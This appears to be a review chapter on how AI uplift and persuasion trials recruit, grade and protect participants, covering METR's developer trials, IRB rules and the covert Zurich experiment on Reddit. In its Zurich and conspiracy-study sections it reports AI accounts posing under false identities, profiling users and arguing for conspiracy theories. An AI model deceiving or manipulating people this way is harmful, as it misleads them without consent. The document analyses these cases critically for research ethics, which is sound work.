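Anthropic first used its own staff as participants in September 2026, when its STEM fellows tried to design a dangerous agent with Mythos 5.1. Their plans were only marginally feasible. Staff may share their employer's hopes for the result, so independent grading is particularly important.

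### Expert graders and blinding

A trial with novice participants can still need dozens of experts to grade their work. Gupta and colleagues recruited 46 technical graders (12 chemical, 12 biological, 11 radiological and 11 nuclear) and 32 operational graders. These add up to 78, but they report 67 experts in the paper's conclusion, probably because the same 11 people graded both the radiological and the nuclear plans and were counted once. Gupta and colleagues note that these two groups were largely the same people.

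The graders had a heavy workload. Going by the published group sizes, participants wrote about 709 plans, including a revised version from each of the 178 people in the two-day group. At least two technical and two operational experts graded each plan, which makes more than 2,800 sets of grades. If the same 11 people did cover both radiological and nuclear plans, they graded about 62 plans each on average, twice as many as the chemists and biologists. Tired graders are less consistent, which adds noise. They would also bias the comparison if they mostly graded one group's plans later.

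When two graders differed by at least 3 points on an 11-point scale, or by at least 30 percentage points on an estimate of likelihood, another expert graded the plan. The researchers then averaged all the grades. They didn't tell graders whether the writer had used the model, which kept expectations about AI from directly affecting the scores.

Graders may still have guessed from the writing style whether a plan's writer had access to AI. Researchers can test for this by asking graders to guess after they score each plan. If they are right much more than half the time, the blinding has partly failed. The team also recruited graders through a network similar to the one it used for participants, which included professors and student mailing lists. A professor could therefore have been given a plan to grade by a student they knew, so it would be worth checking for such connections before handing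 out the plans.

Blinding doesn't make grades comparable between fields. Experts judged the model's instructions to be expert-level in 69 percent of the chemical plans written with AI but 19 percent of the biological ones. The model may know more about chemistry, or the biologists may have been stricter. The gap between radiological plans (68 percent) and nuclear ones (26 percent) is harder to explain by strictness, because mostly the same people graded both. Comparing people with and without AI in the same field avoids most of this problem, if strict and lenient graders see a similar mix of plans from each group.

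### Developers who won't work without AI

Software developers are easier to find than virologists, but many no longer want to be in a control group. Two METR trials show how this can distort a result. In the first, in early 2025, 16 experienced developers were paid $150 an hour to work on open-source projects they already knew. They listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly allowed or banned AI for each one. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed (confidence interval 2 to 39 percent).

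METR started a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, 10 of whom had taken part in the first. The trial covered more than 800 tasks, and METR paid the developers $50 an hour. With AI, tasks took returning developers 18 percent less time (confidence interval from 38 percent less to 9 percent more) and new developers 4 percent less (from 15 percent less to 9 percent more). But in February, METR (2026) announced that these figures did not reliably measure AI's effect and that it was changing the trial's design.

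The main reason was that more developers were refusing to take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Of those who did join, 30 to 50 percent told METR in a survey that they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One developer described avoiding tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. If METR banned AI on such a task, the developer would work 18 extra hours for $900, compared with $2,700 at the old rate. The pay cut therefore probably made this selection worse, though METR thinks developers' higher expectations of AI mattered more.

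Suppose AI saves 5 percent of the time on 70 percent of a developer's tasks and 50 percent on the other 30 percent, and that all the tasks would take equally long without it. The average saving is 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5 percent. If the developer doesn't submit two thirds of the tasks on which AI helps most, the trial measures (0.7 × 5 + 0.1 × 50)/0.8 = 10.6 percent. The trial also underestimates the saving if it loses the developers who benefit most. Random assignment can't correct this, because METR assigns only the tasks that developers submit.

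The bias makes the measured speedup too low, as long as the people and tasks expected to benefit most from AI also tend to be the ones that do. Those expectations can be badly wrong: in the 2025 trial, developers thought afterwards that AI had saved them about 20 percent of their time, when it had slowed them down. But a general tendency to overestimate AI wouldn't remove the bias. That would happen only if developers also couldn't tell which tasks AI helps with more, which seems unlikely when one of them expects AI to cut a task from 20 hours to 2.

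It is harder to tell whether other problems made the speedup look larger or smaller. Some developers were less likely to finish a task if METR had banned AI for it, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the longest ones, the tasks they did finish would make working without AI look faster than it was, so the trial would again understate the speedup. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, and found it hard to say how long the task had taken. Others reported that the quality of their work differed with and without AI, so a comparison of times might miss differences in output.

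*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), an outside reanalysis, estimates a speedup of about 20 percent after adjusting for missing tasks and developers. Its author chose values that favour a high speedup, to see how much selection could matter, and doesn't offer 20 percent as a best guess. METR believes AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but calls its data only very weak evidence of the size of the increase.

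METR is considering several other designs. It could give everyone fixed tasks, which would stop developers from choosing what to submit, but the trial would no longer measure their ordinary work. It could run shorter, more intensive trials, possibly with higher pay, so that developers find it easier to accept working without AI. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. That would make developers less selective about which tasks they submit, but more people might refuse to join, and METR would need more developers because it could no longer compare each person's tasks with and without AI.

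Trials with scientists are likely to have the same problem. Anthropic says it measures uplift against what people could do with the tools of 2023, so its control groups have to give up AI that many biologists now use at work. Before assigning anyone to a group, researchers can ask applicants whether they would accept either one, then publish how many refused and how much those people already use AI. This wouldn't bring those people into the trial, but it would suggest which way their absence biases the result.

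### What researchers who run uplift trials report

Much of what is known about recruitment in unpublished trials comes from interviews by Paskov and colleagues. They approached 53 researchers in July and August 2025, and 16 agreed to talk. They found candidates through published studies and by asking each interviewee for more names. Later interviewees often named people already on the list, which suggests that the team had identified much of a small field. Fourteen of the 16 worked at American institutions. Only one worked at an AI company, despite repeated invitations, so the interviews contain little about how AI companies recruit for their own trials.

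The studies that interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, which is respectable for a trial of students, but sizes varied widely, and only three studies had more than 1,000 people. Seven were at least partly about the worst harm that someone could do with AI, so their participants could only stand in for that person. Interviewees said they sometimes chose a more uniform group to reduce variation or dropout, even though it was less representative.

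Interviewees suggested several ways to deal with differences in AI skill. Researchers can admit only people above a certain level, but this shrinks an already small pool. They can train everyone, which takes hours of expensive time. They can also measure skill in advance and randomise strong and weak users separately, which costs little and prevents the imbalance between groups that can arise by chance in a small trial. This last option seems best for most expert trials, as long as researchers measure skill with a short practical test rather than by asking participants how confident they are.

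Participants can also affect each other's results. A participant with AI access may pass on a useful method to a colleague in the control group, who then benefits from AI without using it. Interviewees proposed recruiting from different places, scheduling the groups at different times, and lending out laptops that block AI sites. These measures are harder to apply in a specialised field, where people at different universities may talk every week.

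Another proposal was an amnesty after the trial, in which people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Amnesties cost almost nothing and should produce more honest answers, though some people who used AI still won't admit it. Researchers can use the answers to estimate the amount of contamination, which is safer than dropping those who confess. Weak rewards for success may also reduce cheating, but they make the trial less realistic.

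Interviewees recommended hiding group membership from both graders and data analysts. This does not remove participants' own expectations of AI, which make trials harder to compare. For example, participants may use the same model differently if one team introduces it as a brilliant scientist and another as an experimental tool.

Recruiting scarce experts can take months, and the AI may change during that time. One interviewee who worked on cybersecurity found that a model had begun to refuse more requests even though its name was the same. In a trial, people who joined after such a change would receive a different treatment from those who joined before it. The developer can prevent this by keeping a fixed version available until the trial ends, but outside researchers can only request this, not enforce it.

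In the post for METR, Righetti puts the cost of the Boston trial at $1.9 million, or about $12,400 per participant, and says it took a team of four more than a year. Righetti thinks the main obstacle is a shortage of people who can organise such trials, more than the cost, and that adding another model to a trial already running is fairly easy. One of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees pointed out that testing a model after the trial has ended means recruiting a new group. Teams planning to compare models should therefore test them in the same trial, especially if they need experts who may not agree to come back.

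For ordinary professional work, companies could avoid much of the recruitment problem by studying staff who are getting AI anyway. Many firms introduce new tools in stages, and an interviewee suggested that they work with academics to use the delay as an experiment. Staff still waiting for the tool serve as the control group, and they include people who would never volunteer for a paid study. The order in which staff get the tool should be random, or at least unrelated to who is keenest or most skilled. This approach wouldn't work for studying attack planning, but it would suit questions like METR's.

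### What authors should report about participants

*STREAM (ChemBio)* mainly covers automated tests of AI models, but it also asks authors to report on any people who provide a comparison or grade the answers. They should describe the human comparison group, how they recruited it and how they got its members to perform at their best. They should also describe the graders and the grading process, and state how closely the graders agreed.

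Anthropic's account of its virus trial meets some of these requests by giving the number of people in each group, their level of training and the time they had. Including the time is an improvement, as one of Paskov and colleagues' interviewees complained that model reports often leave it unclear whether participants had a day or a week. But the account leaves out how Anthropic found the biologists, who graded the protocols and how closely the graders agreed.

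Secrecy is a weak reason for omitting participants' fields, years of experience, pay and route of recruitment, because these details would rarely help an attacker. If they might identify someone in a small field, authors can combine categories. For dangerous information, *STREAM (ChemBio)* recommends that developers leave it out of public reports, show it to an independent body and publish a statement from that body.

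*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* offers 33 guidelines for such trials. Researchers should name the population they want to learn about and specify whether its members are novices or experienced practitioners, and whether they are used to AI. Readers could then distinguish a trial of PhD biologists who had never used a chatbot from a trial of PhD biologists hired through an AI contractor.

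The guidelines also set a significance threshold of 0.005 for new claims about cause and effect, ten times stricter than the usual 0.05. This reduces false alarms but would make real effects harder to detect in expert trials. A trial with 63 people per group has an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of half a standard deviation at the usual threshold, but only a 50 percent chance at the stricter one. Raising that to 80 percent would take about 107 people per group. When the question is whether a model helps people build weapons, missing a real effect may be much worse than a false alarm, so a small trial that fails the stricter test shouldn't count as evidence of safety. The guidelines also call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which are more useful here because they show how large a benefit the trial could have missed.

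## Ethical review of studies that may cause harm

Most universities require researchers to get a committee's approval before they experiment on people. American committees, known as institutional review boards (IRBs), apply the Common Rule, a regulation that about twenty federal departments and agencies share. An IRB needs at least five members, including a non-scientist and someone with no other tie to the institution. It can approve a study, require changes, reject it, or stop it after it has started.

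### What an IRB must weigh

Under the Common Rule, an IRB may approve a study only if the researchers have reduced the risks to participants as far as a sound design allows. The remaining risks must be reasonable given any benefits to participants and the importance of the knowledge the study may produce. Selection must also be equitable, so a team can't run an unpleasant experiment on people who find it hard to say no, such as its own students. Researchers must normally obtain informed consent after explaining the purpose, procedures and foreseeable risks and telling people that they can stop at any time without penalty.

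Researchers running a deception experiment can't explain everything to participants in advance, and the rule allows for this in two ways. One is an exemption for "benign behavioral interventions", which are brief, harmless and unlikely to have a lasting adverse effect, and which the researchers don't expect participants to find offensive or embarrassing. Participants must be adults who agree to take part. If the researchers will mislead them about the study's purpose, participants must also agree to that beforehand. In an experiment on phone contracts, for example, the researchers could state on the consent form that they will hide part of the purpose until the end, without saying which part.

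The other way is for the IRB to waive or alter the consent requirement. It must find that:

- the study involves no more than minimal risk
- the researchers could not practicably do the study without the waiver
- if the study uses identifiable private information, it could not practicably use anonymous information instead
- the waiver will not harm participants' rights and welfare
- the researchers will give participants more information afterwards, whenever that is appropriate.

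Minimal risk means that any harm is no more likely or serious than the harms people ordinarily encounter in daily life or in routine examinations. This standard is hard to apply to persuasion. Many people come across conspiracy theories online every week, so an IRB could reasonably decide that a ten-minute conversation promoting one poses minimal risk. But a chatbot that tailors false claims to one person and answers every objection may have more effect than a video that person can scroll past.

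### When the rule binds an AI company

The Common Rule covers research that a participating federal agency conducts or funds, so an AI company that pays for its own persuasion or uplift study generally doesn't have to follow it. Exceptions include Maryland, where state law extends the federal requirements to all research on people. The rule also defines research as work designed to produce generalisable knowledge, so a company could argue that a test of one unreleased model is product testing rather than research.

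Universities usually apply the rule to research by their own staff, whoever funds it, so a study that a company runs with academics often goes to a university's IRB. A professor who only forwards a company's recruitment email doesn't normally trigger that review. Companies can also pay a commercial IRB to review a study. One reason is that many journals ask for proof of ethics approval, though this doesn't affect a company that reports its trial only in a system card.

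### Committees in Britain and the EU

Britain has no equivalent of the Common Rule for ordinary behavioural research. The law requires committee approval for some kinds of study, such as clinical trials of medicines, but a survey experiment usually needs approval only if a university or funder requires it. EU countries share a regulation on clinical trials but differ in how they review social science. In both Britain and the EU, data protection law covers private companies as well as universities. It gives special protection to information about ethnicity and political opinions, which a company can use only if it has a specific legal ground.

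Recent persuasion studies generally report some form of review. An Oxford committee, a board inside the UK AI Security Institute and a committee at MIT approved Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments on 707 issues. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), which matched participants live with a person or an AI, reports the first two kinds of approval. *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a study of spoken conversations about feminism, reports IRB approval and data handling that complied with EU law.

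| Study | Review reported | Consent reported |
|---|---|---|
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 707 issues | Oxford, UK AI Security Institute, MIT | Yes |
| *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* | Oxford, UK AI Security Institute | Yes, without saying whether the partner was human |
| *The AI's Poker Face* | IRB | Yes |
| Yan and colleagues, hidden AI teammates | University ethics committee | Yes, without saying that a teammate might be an AI |
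| Hong and colleagues, laboratory trial | Advarra, a commercial IRB | Yes, in writing |
| Gupta and colleagues, attack planning | None mentioned | None mentioned |

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers linked to the University of Zurich ran a persuasion experiment on people who hadn't agreed to take part. It took place on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to a reply that changes their view. According to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*, the researchers used deltas to measure success.

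According to Jaidka and Ahmed's *How Far Did They Go?* (2026), language models wrote sixteen possible replies to each post, another model picked the best in a tournament, and one of 34 accounts posted it after a random delay. Some replies were generic, and some came from a model trained on replies that had earned deltas in the past. For others, a model first read the poster's history and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics. The instructions for this step, quoted in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that the users had "provided informed consent and agreed to donate their data".

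The accounts also used invented identities. One posed as a male survivor of statutory rape, another as a trauma counsellor, and another as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. Jaidka and Ahmed later found that 43 percent of 1,532 comments claimed a personal identity and 65 percent appealed to personal experience. The experimenters said they had read every comment to make sure it wasn't harmful, so they evidently didn't consider these claims harmful.

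The ethics committee of the university's Faculty of Arts and Social Sciences had reviewed the plan in April 2024. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that the study was one of four in a project on using AI to reduce political polarisation. The committee called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The researchers told participants nothing in advance, and the forum bans undisclosed AI. The university told 404 Media that the committee's advice was not legally binding. An American IRB reviewing a federally funded study could have withheld approval until the team made the changes.

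The forum's moderators learned of the experiment on 17 March 2025, when the researchers wrote to them after it had ended. In *META*, their announcement to members on 26 April, the moderators said that the researchers had switched from arguments based on values to personalised ones without going back to the ethics committee (CMV Mod Team, 2025). They had asked the university to apologise, try to prevent publication, review how the study was approved and require moderators' permission for such studies in future. The committee's chair replied that the principal investigator had received a formal warning and that the committee would consult communities before future experiments. The committee had no legal power to stop publication, and the university thought that suppressing the results would be disproportionate because it considered them important and the risks minimal.

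Reddit's chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level" and announced legal demands. Reddit banned all 34 accounts, although it had already caught most of them, and only 13 were on the moderators' list of still-active accounts. Research Live reports that the researchers then apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

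Their draft reported that the AI was three to six times as successful as people, according to Horizons' *The Reddit moderators rightfully think of themselves as protectors* (2025). Outsiders can't properly check that figure. Reddit let the moderators release an archive of the AI comments, which Jaidka and Ahmed used, but the archive doesn't show which model or type of argument produced each comment, and it has fewer comments than the 1,783 that The Decoder reports.

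Nobody has clearly accepted responsibility for the experiment. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's position that the researchers are responsible, because the lead researcher left in September 2024 and began the experiment only afterwards. The researchers have stayed anonymous, saying they fear reprisals. The canton's data protection commissioner was concerned about the profiling but didn't yet know whether to investigate the university or individuals. The researchers had nevertheless cited the university's approval number when they wrote to the moderators. A committee could prevent this by making its approval lapse when the lead researcher leaves.

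### Realism and social value against consent

The researchers argued that disclosing the AI would have made the study unfeasible, that the forum's members ask for arguments against their views, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rules. The first argument has some merit. People who know they may be talking to an AI are more suspicious. Participants in a paid study also have to read what the AI writes, while Reddit users can ignore it, check its claims or prefer someone else's reply. An online study with informed consent can't easily reproduce the experience of defending one's own opinion in front of a familiar community.

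But the need for secrecy applied only to the people posting. It doesn't explain why the researchers kept the plan from the moderators, who say they would have refused. The Common Rule allows a waiver of consent for research that can't practicably be done with consent. If an expected refusal counted as impracticable, researchers could avoid asking the people most likely to object.

Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that before waiving consent she would look for risks no greater than those of daily life, a question that no other method could answer, and likely knowledge that justified the study. She said researchers should tell participants about the study as soon as possible and let them withdraw their data. Researchers also need permission from whoever looks after the community, just as they would from a school's administration before studying its pupils.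 Hurst thought the fake trauma therapist probably took the experiment out of the low-risk category, but added that a committee might not have foreseen it.

Critics also disputed the study's value. Pursuit's *We can't tell if we're being persuaded by a person* objects that it didn't control for bots, trolls, deleted posts or the way deltas work. If some posters were using AI, the experiment partly measured how well one model persuades another. Posters also award deltas publicly and soon after reading a reply, so a delta can't show whether the poster still holds the new view a month later. Weak methods undermine the study's ethical defence, which rests on the value of the knowledge.

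The researchers thought the bots had done little harm, but they hadn't followed up with the people who received the replies, and there is little evidence about how much individuals were harmed. The harm to the forum is easier to see. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University, quoted in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. An IRB that considers only the risk to each person could miss this kind of harm.

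Other designs keep some of the realism. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum, which doesn't deceive its members but can't show whether the original poster would have been persuaded. The participants in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) agreed to a conversation without being told whether their partner was human. Researchers could also ask a forum's moderators and members to agree to a study lasting several months, in which a few unmarked replies would come from an AI. The volunteers might be unusual, and warier than other members at first, but they would be arguing about their own opinions on a forum they already use.

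Covert experiments on Reddit have continued. *A field experiment of social influence and behavioral contagion with bots* (2026) gave users awards from human and bot accounts whose profiles stated that purpose. The researchers didn't get consent, and planned to debrief people through a public post when the study was published. They argued that private messages would be pointless because users wouldn't remember the award. An unexpected award is much less risky than a false story about rape, but many of those affected will never see the post, and those who do will see it too late to withdraw their data before publication.

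Researchers who only read public posts often don't seek ethics review. The Common Rule treats a reply written for an experiment as an intervention, but analysing public posts often falls outside its definition of human subjects research. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* cites a 2021 review in which only 13.9 percent of Reddit studies mentioned ethics review. It also describes a British paper whose authors retracted it after it distressed the community they had studied, although they said they had ethical approval.

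### Whether debriefing undoes a false belief

Researchers who mislead participants usually promise to correct the false belief afterwards. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested how well this works. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and an AI argued for or against it. The researchers then told participants who had heard arguments for it that the AI had misled them, and used a second AI conversation to rebut the false claims.

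| Average change in belief, on a 100-point scale | Model without safeguards | Ordinary GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| After the AI argued for the theory | +13.6 | +11.9 |
| From then until after the correction | −19.2 | −15.4 |
| Overall, compared with the start | −5.8 | −3.2 |

The correction more than reversed the average effect, which is encouraging, but people gave their final answer right after learning that the AI had lied, so some may have said what they thought the researchers wanted. Some people could also remain misled even though the average fell below its starting point. If nine tenths of participants ended 10 points below their starting belief and one tenth ended 30 points above it, the average would be 6 points below. A follow-up some weeks later, with results for the least-corrected participants reported separately, would be better evidence.

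The misleading conversations also raised belief in other conspiracy theories that the AI hadn't discussed, and increased trust in AI. The correction addressed the claims in the conversation, so it may not have undone either effect. The result also doesn't show that a weaker debriefing would work, and few studies give each participant a personal rebuttal. *The AI's Poker Face* gave participants the AI's instructions, a warning that language models can be inaccurate, and resources on feminism. This is good practice, but it may not change a belief that came from a specific false claim.

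Political persuasion is even harder to undo, because there may be no correct opinion to restore. Researchers can correct false claims and reveal that the chatbot was instructed to take one side, but they shouldn't tell participants what to think about the minimum wage. It is also hard to decide when to debrief. If a team wants to know whether an effect lasts a month, debriefing participants on the first day will spoil the measurement, but waiting leaves any false claims uncorrected for a month, which may include polling day. A reasonable compromise is to correct factual errors immediately and explain the full design after the follow-up.

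Researchers can also design a study to cause less harm. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, its effect in favour of conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, and the share of its relevant claims that were clearly false fell from 23 to 6 percent. But a study with this instruction would not measure how well an AI can lie.

### Distress, pay and withdrawal

Debriefing does little to help a participant who is troubled by the task itself. In Amazon's trial, Gupta and colleagues asked people to spend at least six hours writing a fictional attacker's plan in the first person. In the chemical, biological and radiological scenarios, the attacker was a man from the online "incel" movement who aimed to cause at least 100 casualties at a public event.

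Facilitators checked in with participants, fixed technical problems and made sure the plans were complete. Gupta and colleagues mention no ethics committee, consent form or debriefing. Amazon and its contractor may have used them without reporting it, but readers can't tell whether students knew before they arrived that they would be planning a mass killing, or whether anyone asked them afterwards how they felt. The plans also create a privacy risk, because a student could find it hard to explain an attack plan that leaked with their name on it.

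For work like this, a consent form should describe the content plainly, and people should be able to leave without losing pay for the hours they have worked. In their laboratory trial, Hong and colleagues promised that participants who left early would keep this pay, but not the completion bonus. On Prolific, people can leave a study at any time, but usually without pay, which seems acceptable for a ten-minute chat. For a long or upsetting task, the team should arrange partial payment so that people who stop don't lose all their pay.

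Platforms also allow deception. The hidden-teammate study by Yan and colleagues, for example, deceived participants on Prolific, who were paid about £9 an hour. The debriefing should come before the page that triggers payment, so that people have a reason to stay for it. Researchers can use the platform to message anyone who leaves early.

If participants can withdraw their data after the debriefing, those who do may be the ones the AI fooled most badly. Losing them biases the result, as other exclusions after the treatment do. Researchers shouldn't try to talk people out of withdrawing, but they can report how many withdrew from each group and calculate bounds on the effect.

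### Harm to people outside the study

An uplift trial could teach someone a dangerous skill, or its published results could show an attacker which model to use and for which step. The people harmed would not have consented to the study, and an IRB has little authority to protect them. Under the Common Rule, IRBs must weigh risks to participants but "should not consider possible long-range effects of applying knowledge gained in the research".

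This limit is sensible for most research. It stops a committee from blocking a study of welfare or policing because its members dislike the policies that might follow. But in a trial of whether AI helps people make weapons, the main danger is that someone will misuse the knowledge. An IRB could follow the rule correctly, conclude that participants are safe and never discuss misuse. Its members may also know nothing about virology. An institutional biosafety committee, which reviews work with biological materials, can help with laboratory accidents, but a written attack plan involves no such materials.

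In Amazon's trial, participants worked with the model to produce 353 plans before the company added its later safeguards. Of these plans, 78 were in the radiological field, where the model passed the threshold. The graders thought most plans were unlikely to succeed. Even so, Gupta and colleagues describe checking participants' studies and affiliations, but don't describe screening participants for signs that they might misuse what they learned.

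Persuasion experiments during an election can also affect people outside the study, although they usually change few votes. In the 2024 American experiment described earlier, 2,306 people talked with a chatbot supporting Harris or Trump. If half were assigned to each chatbot and 2 percent of each half changed their vote to its candidate, each candidate would have gained about 23 votes, spread across the country. Assigning equal numbers to each side makes the expected net effect small, unless one side's chatbot is much more persuasive. The same experiment could matter more in a close local election, so researchers should avoid small constituencies or wait until voting has ended.

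The British petition experiments had a more direct effect: they raised signing rates on real petitions by 13 to 20 percentage points, or roughly 130 to 200 extra signatures for every 1,000 people in the treatment groups. The petitions' recipients saw these signatures, which researchers had used AI to persuade people to add. The researchers could have avoided this by using a copy of the petition site that discarded signatures, but participants would have had to believe the copy was real.

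### How the Boston laboratory trial handled oversight

Active Site's trial had much more oversight than the law appears to require. Hong and colleagues acknowledge grants only from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, and two private funders, so the Common Rule probably didn't apply. The team still obtained approval for its protocol from Advarra, a commercial IRB. Advarra depends on fees from the organisations it reviews, which could make it reluctant to refuse them, but a committee inside a small non-profit would hardly be more independent.

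Advarra also approved every amendment, which the Zurich team's committee had no chance to do. Some amendments were small, such as the Boston team's decision on the second day to relax the standard for moving on from a pipetting exercise because so few people had met it. Submitting small changes is a burden, but a team that decides for itself which changes need review may fail to submit an important one.

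The team used substitute tasks to limit the danger to others. Participants grew human cells that had tested negative for human pathogens, assembled DNA in a harmless strain of bacteria, and produced a virus that carried a gene for a green fluorescent protein and doesn't cause disease. The team chose unconnected tasks so that the products of different tasks couldn't be combined to make something dangerous. Participants worked in a supervised laboratory after safety training, and the team logged their searches and conversations with the models. An institutional biosafety committee was also involved.

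Substitutes reduce the danger of what participants make more than the danger of what they learn. The tasks were informative because a person making a harmful virus would need similar techniques. The added risk still seems low, since many biology students learn these techniques and only nine participants completed all three core tasks. A trial with tasks closer to making a real weapon would be more informative, but it would also teach participants more of the dangerous skills. In the post for METR, Righetti argues that trials with teams of experts working on dual-use research will need more oversight than this one.

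An advisory board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security covered some of what an IRB does not. It advised on the study's design, assessed the ethical risks of publishing and authorised publication. The acknowledgements name ten members, including one representative each from two of the study's funders, the Frontier Model Forum and Sentinel Bio. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the study's design or conduct, but these two were represented on the board that authorised publication.

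There is no sign that they misused this position, and two members out of ten couldn't have outvoted the others. But the trial wasn't a hard test, because it found no significant benefit from AI on its main outcome, and AI developers would have little reason to hide that result. If AI had tripled the success rate, a developer's representative and a biosecurity expert might both have wanted to delay publication, for very different reasons, and outsiders couldn't have told which reason was behind a delay.

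Preregistration offers some protection because people who know that a trial took place can ask what happened to it. A board could also have members with no ties to funders decide which details are too dangerous to publish, and commit before the trial to publishing at least the main result. If even the main result seems too dangerous to publish, the board could give the full report to a government body and announce that it has done so.
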